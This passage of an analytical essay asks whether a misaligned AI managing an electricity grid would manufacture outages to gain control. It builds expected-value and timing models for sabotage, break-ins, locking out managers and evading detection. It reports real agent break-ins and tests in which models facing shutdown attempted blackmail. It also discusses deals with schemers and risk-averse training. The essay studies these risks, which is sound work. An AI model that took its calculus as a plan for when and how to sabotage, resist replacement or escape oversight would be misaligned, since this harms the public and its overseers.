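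The organisations that the agents broke into were no quicker to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its agents had broken into, and neither had detected anything. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of the break-in from an email OpenAI sent 84 days afterwards. The agency took another five days to confirm that the portal was vulnerable and take it offline. A developer that keeps records of what its model does may be better able to catch it than a customer whose equipment has failed.

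Developers also differed in how soon they told the public. Anthropic published its findings within a week. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It hadn't thought public disclosure was necessary because the model had done no damage, although it said it had made sure the affected companies knew. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. OpenAI said the delay between finding the Medicare break-in and reporting it was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

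Discovery by the developer is usually more dangerous to a misaligned AI than public disclosure, because the developer can retrain the AI before the public hears anything. Public disclosure has more effect on how much customers trust the AI. An electricity company that hears nothing for six weeks may keep expanding a model's authority even though the developer already has reason to distrust the model.

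None of these agents was carrying out a long deception. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The models had been told they had no internet access, and for much of the time they thought the real systems were part of the test, although one continued after recognising that its target was real. Google said Gemini stopped once it realised it had reached real companies. The Medicare agent was researching health spending. An AI that wanted to hide its actions might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

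A manufactured crisis, though, has to alarm people to work. Nobody was investigating the Medicare portal in June, because nothing appeared to be wrong with it. If a blackout cuts off a hospital, engineers start looking for the cause the same day. We can't determine from the figures in the table which difference matters more. We also can't use them to estimate how likely detection is, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found.

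### What the AI would lose

If the developer caught the AI manufacturing a crisis, the AI would probably lose any authority it had gained, and the developer might shut it down or retrain it. By the AI's own standards, successful retraining could be as bad as a shutdown, because the retrained model would no longer pursue the same goals.

If the AI is caught, its sibling models, which the same developer trained in similar ways, might suffer too. A developer that caught one model causing outages would want to know whether the others were too. No real case shows this directly, but Anthropic examined its own models because a competitor's had misbehaved, and a developer would have even more reason to examine a model's siblings. This would deter the AI only if it cares what happens to its siblings, most obviously because they share its goals.

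Suppose the AI's present position is worth 50 to it, and its siblings' positions are worth another 50. If it were discovered, it would lose all the value of its own position and half the value of theirs, a total of 75. Over five crises with a 10 per cent risk of discovery each, its expected loss is about 31. An AI that cared only about its own position would expect to lose about 20. An AI with more allies among its siblings therefore has more to lose by manufacturing crises, even though those allies might also help it to carry them out.

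If the AI were suspected without proof, it could lose much less than if it were caught. Oldenburg's hospital let Högel move to another job, and an electricity company that was uneasy about its AI maintenance system might likewise cancel the contract without telling anyone why. The AI would lose one customer and could continue elsewhere. But if the company did report its suspicions, the developer could withdraw every copy of the model at once, while a hospital has no such control over a nurse who has left.

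### One break-in or several crises

Direct power-seeking is usually more visible than manufacturing a crisis. If the grid system breaks into the control software and starts operating the equipment, the engineers can see that it is doing something it isn't allowed to do. If it causes a transformer fault instead, there are many possible innocent explanations. For a single attempt, manufacturing a crisis may well be safer for the AI.

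Manufacturing crises can be riskier than a break-in if the AI needs more than one. Suppose a break-in has a 40 per cent chance of detection before the AI has secured control, while each crisis has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of being caught at least once is 34 per cent over four crises and 41 per cent over five, so the break-in is safer if the AI needs five or more. If investigators get better at recognising the pattern, it takes fewer crises to make the break-in the safer choice.

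The AI may also have to keep a manufactured crisis secret for much longer than a direct attempt to take power. Hagen's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy applies well to direct attempts, because an AI that has locked everyone out of the controls no longer needs to hide, provided that people can't switch it off or take the controls back. But if an engineer works out two years later that the AI caused the outages, the managers who delegated authority to it can still take that authority away, unless the AI has used the time to make that impossible.

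The grid system is already responsible for maintenance, so it could let equipment fail by neglecting that work. An AI without that kind of responsibility would first have to get unauthorised access to whatever it wanted to damage. It would then run much of the risk of seeking power directly and still depend on the managers to give it control.

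## How long the AI can afford to wait

If a misaligned AI wants to avoid detection, it can cause fewer crises or put off acting altogether. Yampolskiy thinks a rogue superintelligence might wait for decades. It would lose little by waiting because its lifespan would have no limit, and decades of growing dependence would leave people with little ability to resist. He adds that evolutionary biology and behavioural economics often treat patience as a sign of intelligence.

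People on internet forums have argued the opposite, that a misaligned AI may not have long to wait. An AI may not age, but its developer can retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with a model that has different ones. Another company's AI could also get to power first. A world run by an AI with different goals may be no better for the first AI than a world run by people. They conclude that an AI that expects to lose its chance at power soon should act early, even if it will probably fail.

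Whether patience pays depends on how quickly the AI's chances improve and how likely it is to lose its place in the meantime.

### The best time to act

Suppose the grid system prepares for T years before it makes its attempt. If it is still in place by then, its chance of success is

1 − e^(−kT)

This starts at zero and rises towards 1, and k controls how quickly. If k is 0.2 a year, the chance is 18 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten.

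The replacement hazard, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the developer retires or retrains the system, or that a rival overtakes it, before the system's plan succeeds. If the hazard is constant, the system is still in place after T years with probability e^(−λT). With a hazard of 1 a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. With a hazard of 0.1, it has a 90 per cent chance.

The plan works only if the system lasts until the attempt and the attempt then succeeds, so its overall chance is the product of the two:

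S(T) = e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−kT)) = e^(−λT) − e^(−(λ+k)T)

The best waiting time, T\*, is where S stops rising and starts to fall, which means its derivative is zero:

−λe^(−λT) + (λ + k)e^(−(λ+k)T) = 0

Dividing by e^(−λT) and rearranging gives e^(kT) = 1 + k/λ. Taking logarithms then gives

T\* = ln(1 + k/λ)/k

With k at 0.2 a year, the results are:

| Replacement hazard per year | Best waiting time | Overall chance of success |
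|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 7% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 years | 38% |
| 0.01 | 15 years | 82% |

With a replacement hazard of 1 a year, a system that has prepared for six months has a 9.5 per cent chance of success if it acts now. Waiting another month would raise this to 11 per cent, a relative improvement of about 16 per cent, but carry an 8 per cent risk of replacement. The improvement is larger than the risk, so the system should keep waiting. After eighteen months, another month would bring a relative improvement of only 5 per cent for the same risk, so it has already waited too long.

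The value of k is invented, but however slowly the AI prepares, its best waiting time is never longer than 1/λ, the average time before replacement. Waiting twenty years can therefore make sense only if the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. If k is 0.2, the hazard has to be below about 0.4 per cent.

The formula also assumes that an attempt without any preparation is bound to fail. If the AI already has some chance of success, it should wait less, and it should act immediately if that chance is at least k/(λ + k). With k at 0.2 and a hazard of 1, this threshold is 17 per cent. If the AI improved ten times more slowly, the threshold would be only 2 per cent. So an AI with poor prospects can have the strongest reason to gamble, because waiting improves its chances so little.

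### How long models last

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than fifty tests into an index of how capable models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference could be statistical noise, so a stricter rule would make some leads longer.

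Few plans require an AI to be the most capable model in the world. The grid system only has to be good enough that the electricity company doesn't replace it. Claude 3 Opus had lost the lead by June 2024, but Anthropic kept it available until January 2026. If a plan did require the AI to stay in the lead, a median lead of seven weeks would imply a hazard of about 5 a year.

Retirement dates are a better guide to how long such a system might last. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, combined with the release dates in Epoch AI's data, give the following lifetimes:

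| Model | Released | Retired | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 14 months |

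OpenAI's models don't seem to last long. A thread on its developer forum, *Clarification needed*, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which implies a lifetime of 16 months. A shutdown hazard of about 1 per year is therefore a reasonable estimate for a commercial model, before adding the risk that the developer retrains it or a customer switches earlier.

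However, an AI that could read Anthropic's retirement notices would face something closer to a deadline than a constant hazard. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and it publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current one. If an AI knew it had exactly one year, it could prepare for nearly all of it, and with k at 0.2 its chance of success would be about 18 per cent instead of 7. A year is still far shorter than the decades Yampolskiy describes.

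Some models will last longer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't retire it everywhere. An electricity company that had tested such a model carefully might keep it for many years, as companies do with other industrial software. But the model would still fall behind newer ones. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been about 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

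### Whether popularity protects a model

A developer might hesitate to retire a model that people depend on. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat reported that one critic thought the campaign showed how the model had led people to resist its retirement. OpenAI still decided to end developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

Anthropic usually shuts down old models fully because keeping them available is costly and complex, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made an exception for Claude 3 Opus, partly because the model was popular. The Decoder notes that the company has made no similar commitment for later models. The exception is some evidence that an AI could reduce its risk of being replaced without causing a crisis. But it is only one case, and a popular model without much authority isn't in a good position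 to carry out a plan.

Retirement also may not be permanent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again. A patient AI might put some value on that possibility, but it can't prepare for anything while in storage, and it might return to a world with much more capable rivals.

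Tests suggest that the threat of replacement or shutdown can prompt drastic behaviour in AI models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* mentions simulations in which models that expected to be shut down attempted blackmail and even murder. But these tests gave the models few alternatives, and they don't show that a model would work out a good time to act months in advance.

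### What a model can do in a year

An AI needs both the time for a long plan and the ability to carry it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the real figure could be much higher.

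METR's 16-hour figure measures how much work a task involves, not how long a model can wait between steps. The grid system's scheme takes months, but a plan that needs an hour's work each month might involve only 12 hours of work in a year. The hard part is keeping track of the plan, noticing when circumstances have changed, and never making a revealing mistake.

Models can already work for much longer than 16 hours on some tasks. In MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR, models spent weeks at a time rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 per cent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, while the grid system can't test its scheme on the managers without taking the risk it is trying to avoid.

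Waiting also doesn't make a model more capable unless someone retrains it. Until then, it can learn about the managers and build up a good record, but its weights stay the same. Retraining could improve its abilities but also change its goals, so an AI that wants to become more capable may have to risk losing the goals it has.

### Goals that last long enough

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines when an AI would have reason to behave well now to gain power later. He uses "scheming" more narrowly than *AI Behind Closed Doors* does, for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to get power for itself or other AIs. Such an AI must understand that it is in training, believe that performing well there will help it get power later, and care about what happens after the current episode, which is the period over which training pressures the model to get good results.

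An AI has reason to scheme in order to escape only if it cares about what happens after it could escape. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an episode lasts ten minutes and the AI wants to collect gold coins over the next six months, but it won't have a chance to escape for at least a year. Although its goal extends well beyond the episode, the AI has no reason to scheme in order to escape.

An AI might instead care about the distant future but give it less weight. If the value it places on success shrinks at a rate ρ per year, ρ has the same effect on the best waiting time as an additional replacement hazard:

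T\* = ln(1 + k/(λ + ρ))/k

An AI that discounts the future at a rate (ρ) of 1 a year should act within a year, even if nobody will ever replace it. Having no lifespan might bring ρ close to zero, as Yampolskiy seems to assume, but it doesn't reduce λ, the rate at which the AI risks being replaced.

The AI's goals also have to survive training while it waits. Many people expect an AI to protect its goals by pretending to be aligned, because training wouldn't change a model that already performs well. Carlsmith is less sure, because training keeps adjusting a model even after it starts pretending, and its goals may be so entangled with its abilities that changing the abilities also changes the goals. He compares the AI to an animal-rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause. The plan still works if the job hardens the activist a little and he donates the money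 anyway, but not if he stops caring about animals.

An AI might accept small changes in goals from one version to the next. A model that wanted paperclips of any colour would still get much of what it wanted from a later version that wanted only blue ones. But small changes can add up to a large one, and each version might accept the next even if the first would have rejected the last.

Finally, the AI needs to expect enough power at the end to justify the wait. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees an AI uprising in a few years. By then many AIs with different goals will be competing for control, and this one might get little or no power. If it could get some of what it wants right away, it might prefer that. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a probability of about 25 per cent that a model somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of the time, would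 be a schemer in his sense.

### Plans that outlive one model

The main argument for waiting is that an AI doesn't need to last if its successors want the same things. Suppose each replacement has a probability q of preserving both the goal and the progress towards it. The AI's effective hazard is then λ(1 − q). If the company replaces its model about once a year and q is 0.9, the hazard falls from 1 to 0.1, and the best waiting time rises from 0.9 years to 5.5. If q is only 0.5, the best waiting time is about 1.7 years and the overall chance of success is 12 per cent. For the best waiting time to reach twenty years, q would have to be at least 0.95, however slowly the AI prepared.

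Carlsmith's example of three successive models shows why a high q is hard to achieve. Writing when these models were hypothetical, he supposed that GPT-6 and GPT-7 could never escape but that GPT-8 could. Even if GPT-6 kept its goal throughout its own training, it would still have to pass the goal on by influencing the training of GPT-7, under supervision and perhaps by doing its own work less well. GPT-7 would then have to do the same for GPT-8. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the goal has a 64 per cent chance of reaching GPT-8. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids much of this difficulty because OpenBrain lets it design its successor, but an AI must already have a great deal of authority to be in that position.

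The models might instead have similar goals by default. Carlsmith expects one generation's values to be closer to the next generation's than to a given human's, since developers use similar designs and training data. This possibility is among those that worry him most, but he also thinks different training might make models' goals diverge more than people's do. A forum post, *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?*, suggests that developers could prevent this overlap by modestly changing each model's structure and starting conditions. That may be too optimistic, because models can differ in many details and still share a general preference for AIs having more power.

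The same post argues that misaligned AIs at around human level would make early, clumsy attempts to gain power because they expected developers to discard them, which would warn people before more capable AIs arrived. This follows if the AIs have unrelated goals and think they have little time. But if they share goals, a weak AI can keep quiet and leave the attempt to a stronger one. So a lack of early attempts would be reassuring only if there were other reasons to think that AIs weren't cooperating across generations.

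AIs with different goals could also make a deal. GPT-6 might secretly help GPT-8 escape in exchange for GPT-8 later using some of its power to advance GPT-6's goal. But GPT-8 doesn't exist when GPT-6 has to decide, and once GPT-8 has escaped, it can break the deal. Some theorists think very capable AIs could solve this by predicting each other's reasoning or checking each other's code. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but doubts that somewhat-superhuman neural networks could do it easily.

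Copies of the same model gain less time by cooperating. If one electricity company cancels its contract, the copies at other companies can carry on with the plan. But a developer usually retires every copy on its own service on the same day. Partner platforms can set different dates, which might give some copies more time, but not decades. A copy that escaped the developer's control would avoid retirement, although newer models could still overtake it.

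A successor that shares the AI's goal must also be able to continue its plan. A new version of the grid system might have the same goal as the old one but no information about which managers were close to dropping the approval step, or what the old version had done to persuade them. The old version could leave a record, but engineers might find it. If the plan depended only on a good reputation, the managers' trust in the product could carry over to the new version without a secret message.

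### Haste and manufactured crises

A high replacement hazard strengthens the case for manufacturing a crisis, because the system can choose when to cause one but may be replaced before a natural one happens. Suppose serious grid failures happen at random about once every two years, a rate of 0.5 a year. If the yearly replacement hazard is λ, the chance that a failure happens before the system is replaced is 0.5/(0.5 + λ). This is 83 per cent with a hazard of 0.1 but only 33 per cent with a hazard of 1.

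A hurried AI may also find useful work too slow. Suppose useful work has k = 0.2 as before, while preparing a crisis is five times faster, with k = 1. Let c be the chance that a fully prepared crisis brings the AI the authority it wants, after allowing for everything that can go wrong. The crisis is the better choice if c is above 27 per cent with a hazard of 1, above 54 per cent with a hazard of 0.1, and above 87 per cent with a hazard of 0.01. In the earlier example of five steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success, the crisis had only a 17 per cent chance of working, which is too low even with a hazard of 1.

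Late discovery matters less to an AI that is about to be replaced. In 2026, developers took about 8 to 16 weeks to learn of some of their agents' unauthorised actions. A model with two months left might expect to be gone before anyone discovered what it had done. This removes one of the main deterrents, unless the AI cares about successors that would suffer from the discovery.

But a model with two months left can't do much with its new authority, either. The managers give control to the grid system as a product, so the next version takes over the controls when the company installs it. If that version has different goals, the old one took the risk for the new one's benefit. With a constant replacement hazard of 1 a year, the model would hold its authority for only a year on average, and repeated outages might shorten that.

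An AI whose successors shared its goals could be content for them to take over the controls, so being replaced would not be a problem. It would also have much less reason to hurry. Several generations could earn trust through useful work, and a manufactured crisis would put all of them at risk if it led the developer to change how it trained its models. The AIs with the most reason to rush are those without such successors, and they will usually get the least use out of any authority a crisis brings. The exception is an AI that needs authority only briefly, for example to escape or to lock its managers out.

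A superintelligence like the one Yampolskiy describes might be able to wait for decades if it could control its own replacement. It would have to spend many years influencing what its developer trained and keeping rivals from overtaking it, without anyone stopping it. An AI that can do all this already has much of the power it would be waiting to gain.

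## The strategies compared in one worked example

A manufactured crisis might be less likely to be detected than a break-in and still be a worse strategy than useful work on reliability, so the comparison has to include all the factors together. Suppose the grid system must choose how to pursue direct control of the equipment. Control is worth 1 to it, being caught is worth 0 because it leads to shutdown or retraining, and carrying on as before is worth 0.2. These values and all the probabilities below are invented.

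If the system tries to seize control, it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and is otherwise captured. If it manufactures five crises, each with a 10 per cent risk of detection, it has a 59 per cent chance of escaping detection. If it does escape, it has a 17 per cent chance of getting control, the figure from the earlier chain of five steps. Waiting for a natural crisis is half as likely to bring control, because the crisis may come too late or be the wrong kind, but the risk that someone discovers the system's goals is only 5 per cent. Earning trust carries the same risk and succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

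If the system avoids capture but doesn't get control, it carries on as before. For every strategy except a break-in, the expected value is therefore

EV = e × [s + (1 − s) × x]

where e is the chance of escaping detection, s is the chance of then getting control, and x is the value of carrying on. For the five crises, this gives 0.59 × (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2), or about 0.20.

| Strategy | Escapes detection | Then gets control | Value normally | Value if replacement is imminent |
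|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn trust | 95% | 15% (5% if replacement is imminent) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Wait for a natural crisis | 95% | 8.5% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Carry on as before | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Manufacture five crises | 59% | 17% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Seize control | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In normal conditions, the system does best by earning trust. If it escapes detection, the five crises give it a better chance of getting control than any other strategy except a break-in, but before rounding they are worth slightly less than carrying on as before. With no risk of detection, they would be worth 0.34, the highest value in the table. They would match earning trust if the risk were about 2 per cent per crisis instead of 10.

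### When replacement is imminent

Now suppose the company will replace the system in two months. Carrying on is worth 0, and building trust is so slow that it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. Manufacturing crises and seizing control are then worth the most, at about 0.10 each.

The deadline favours crises mainly because it leaves too little time to earn trust. If carrying on were worth nothing, but useful work still had a 15 per cent chance of success, earning trust would be worth 0.14 and would still be the best choice.

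Five crises are unlikely to fit into two months, because the system would have to cause one every twelve days and the managers would need time to react to each. Faults so close together would also look suspicious, so the risk of detection would probably be higher than 10 per cent each. If every crisis has the same independent chance of persuading the managers, that chance must be about 3.7 per cent for five crises to reach 17 per cent. Two crises would then be worth only 0.06, and one 0.03. A break-in might take a single night and would still be worth 0.10. The table probably also overstates the value of waiting, since a natural crisis may well not arrive in two months.

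If a single crisis were as persuasive as five, it would be worth 0.15, more than a break-in. So an AI in a hurry would manufacture a crisis only if it expected one or two to be enough.

A deadline also matters only to an AI that cares what happens afterward. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either keep working or confront the people who might shut it down. Confrontation is the better choice only if the AI values the future highly and the losses from confrontation are small compared with the risk of shutdown. If the grid system cared only about its last two months, continuing to work would give it most of what it wanted.

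### The dominance argument

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The dominance argument against manufacturing crises is that an AI has no reason to do visible harm when people are already giving it more responsibility. If its managers are going to hand over control anyway, secretly causing a fault can only put that at risk. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* behaves well for much the same reason.

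Taken literally, the argument works only if useful work is certain to bring the same authority just as soon. The grid system has an 85 per cent chance of failing to get control through useful work, and in some of those cases a blackout might have changed the managers' minds. So useful work doesn't strictly dominate causing a crisis, but it can still have a much higher expected value.

The system could also keep building trust while causing five crises, each with its usual risk of detection. To be worth causing, the five crises would have to raise its chance of getting control from 15 per cent to about 43 per cent. A single crisis would have to raise it to only 19 per cent. The argument that a misaligned AI would not gain by manufacturing crises is therefore strong for a long campaign of sabotage but much weaker for one well-chosen fault.

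It fails most easily when trust has stalled, for example when the managers admire the system's work but still insist that a human approve every change. If the system has no chance of gaining control through useful work, a single crisis with a 17 per cent chance of success is worth 0.30, compared with 0.25 for waiting and 0.20 for carrying on. Five crises would still be slightly worse than carrying on.

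Rare natural crises make this exception more likely. If natural crises were common enough to offer the same 17 per cent chance of control, waiting for one would be worth 0.32, and the system would have no need to cause its own. If trust is still growing, their rarity matters less, because earning trust is worth slightly more than causing even one crisis.

An AI may also need just one permission, and only briefly. The last of the five steps required the managers to leave the system in control for long enough. If an hour is long enough, that step almost always succeeds, and the chance that all five steps succeed rises from 17 to about 24 per cent. A single crisis is then worth 0.35, more than earning trust, provided that useful work is no more likely than before to win the permission.

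Finally, the AI might misjudge its chances. If it believes that each crisis carries a 1 per cent risk of detection when the true risk is 10 per cent, it will value five crises at 0.32 and prefer them to earning trust, though their real value is still 0.20. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI attempting a takeover has a reasonably accurate view of its chances. This is sensible for a very capable AI, but a less capable AI might cause a crisis that a better-informed one would avoid.

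### Offering a deal instead

The grid system could also reveal its goals and bargain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the company grants it something worth 0.5, and the company otherwise retrains it, bargaining is worth 0.15. In normal conditions that is less than carrying on, so the system should keep quiet. Imminent replacement can make a crisis tempting, but bargaining is then the best option available, and it takes only a conversation.

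Barnett is more optimistic about trade. In a 2024 forum post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that he expected misaligned AIs to integrate into society and argue for legal rights instead of overthrowing institutions by force. Once they had rights, they could get jobs and exchange their labour for property. Because specialisation makes trade productive, people might end up better off even though the AIs' goals differed from theirs.

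This kind of trade would also give an AI a reason to avoid manufacturing crises, since it could lose its property and customers if anyone found out. But the grid system has no wages or property to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that powerless agents with no cooperative options have only uncooperative ones left (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*). That goes a little too far, because earning trust is a cooperative option of a sort, but it describes the grid system's position well once the system has stopped gaining trust.

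Two sides may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war, in which fighting gives each side a chance of winning everything but destroys some of what they are fighting over. Both sides could do better by dividing it peacefully, but they fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be severe between people and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can grow so quickly that an agreement that suits both sides this year may not suit the stronger side next year.

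An AI about to be replaced is instead losing power. After its replacement, it can't do anything if the company breaks its promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes reassuring the AI by having a foundation hold the payment and represent its interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it agreed to.

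Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers AIs with less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its fictional example, CoCo-Q, finds several security flaws in its data centre but never attempts a takeover, because none of them offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of getting caught. It does carry out subtle sabotage, mostly of research that might expose it or change its goals. A later model, CoCo-R, replaces it within the year, and the story ends in an AI takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the takeover unless CoCo-R shares its goals or chooses to reward it, so a modest offer from people could easily have been worth more to it.

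### How credible a deal must be

*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* calculates how much an AI must trust people before it prefers a deal to defiance. In its example, the AI wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100. People promise to put them there if the AI behaves well until 2030 and passes a later inspection.

Let t be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that people will honour the deal. In a simplified version, whoever ends up in control can certainly deliver the cubes, and there is no risk that people and the AI both lose control. If the AI complies, it gets its cubes with probability

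t(1 − f)

where f is the chance that the inspectors wrongly find it guilty. If it defies people, it gets them with probability

τ + t × u

where τ is the chance that defiance succeeds and u is the chance that it fails without anyone noticing. The second term is there because an AI that fails unnoticed can still collect its reward.

Suppose the grid system faces imminent replacement and f is 5 per cent. A failed break-in always ends in capture, so u is 0, and the system should prefer the deal if t is above about 11 per cent. For five manufactured crises, τ is again about 0.10, but u is 0.59 × 0.83, or 0.49, so the system should accept the deal only if t is above 22 per cent. A secret saboteur is harder to deter with a deal than an open rebel because it can pretend to have kept the bargain. If fewer than 49 per cent of honest AIs passed inspection, a more credible promise would make sabotage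 more attractive.

Deals require less trust when detection is better or when people trade for things they can check immediately. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes evidence of misalignment as the most promising thing to trade for, because people can often verify it at once. A promise not to cause outages is much harder to verify. The post also notes that an AI company may have no authority to offer what the AI wants, and that AIs might improve so fast that there is only a short period when deals are both necessary and strong enough to stop them.

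There is little real evidence about deals. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases offering a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So the experiment doesn't show that the payment made the difference, and a model that objects to a task doesn't necessarily have a secret plan.

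Transformer also raises a problem that is close to a manufactured crisis. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme in order to sell the evidence. The company could reduce this incentive by paying only for misconduct from before the offer, if it could establish when the misconduct happened.

### Attitudes to risk and modest goals

Suppose the grid system's present position gives it a fifth of the computing capacity that control would bring. A risk-neutral AI, for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much, would value its position at 0.2. A risk-averse AI gains less from each extra unit, so it might value the same position at 0.5, or even 0.9. A risk-seeking AI might value it at only 0.05. With the original probabilities, the strategies then have these values:

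| Strategy | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Very risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn trust | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Wait for a natural crisis | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Carry on as before | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Manufacture five crises | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Seize control | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Manufacturing five crises isn't the best choice in any column. A risk-seeking AI prefers it to carrying on, but still does better by earning trust. A very risk-averse AI won't even make a special effort to earn trust, because it won't accept the 5 per cent risk of losing its position.

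Modest goals usually have the same effect as risk aversion, since an AI that already has most of what it wants values carrying on highly. But a modest goal can be entirely unmet. Suppose the grid system wants only to stop updates to its own software, and the managers install one every month. Carrying on is worth nothing to it, and permission to stop the updates would satisfy it completely. If one crisis had a 17 per cent chance of winning that permission, the crisis would be worth 0.15, just ahead of earning trust at 0.14. People should be able to reach a bargain with an AI like this by conceding little, if they know what it wants.

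Risk aversion makes no difference when replacement is imminent. Every plan then ends in either control or nothing, so even a very cautious AI chooses the plan most likely to succeed. Caution affects the choice only if the AI has an intermediate outcome to protect, which a payment can provide.

This is the idea behind Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources and then paying them. One of its examples is an AI with the utility function

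u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so control of the universe is worth barely more to this AI than a thousand dollars. If it has a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion and a 51 per cent chance of receiving a promised payment, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe.

The grid system would accept less money, about $110, because its best plan has only a 10 per cent chance of success when replacement is imminent. This figure uses the same utility function and a 15 per cent chance that people would pay. It also assumes that the system couldn't both cause crises and collect the money. The approach also fails if the AI thinks its plan is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, as a very powerful AI might.

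An AI can be too risk-averse. Forethought's example AI would turn down a near-certain chance to steal $10 in favour of a 51 per cent chance of $394, but a more cautious AI would take the $10. The more cautious AI would be unlikely to black out a city to gain more authority, but it might repeatedly steal small amounts.

It isn't yet clear how reliably developers could produce the right degree of caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. They then offered the models gambles in unfamiliar formats. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the original test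 format. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious in every test of its degree of risk aversion.

All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. That might make a manufactured crisis less attractive, since its benefits come later, but it might also make an AI less interested in money that a foundation will hold for years. The tests involved hypothetical choices, so they can't show whether a misaligned model would turn down a real opportunity for sabotage.

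A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected that risk-averse AIs might rebel only when they were almost certain to succeed, so people would lose the warning that an early, failed attempt would have given them. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. Payment works if the AI has poor prospects. But a risk-averse AI that is steadily gaining trust already has a position it values, which it would lose by confessing. To persuade it to confess, people would have to make the payment seem at least as secure as that position.

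## How training could produce the pattern without a plan

So far we have assumed that the grid system weighs its options and picks the best one. Training could also leave it with a habit of causing faults and repairing them, even if it never compared that habit with the alternatives. This would be a selection effect, meaning a pattern that spreads because training or buyers reward it, whether or not any person or AI intends it.

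Reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to produce this pattern. A system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts it so that actions with high rewards become more common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Developers use the same method to improve language models at coding and mathematics. But the reward only approximates what the developers want, and any behavior that raises it tends to become more common.

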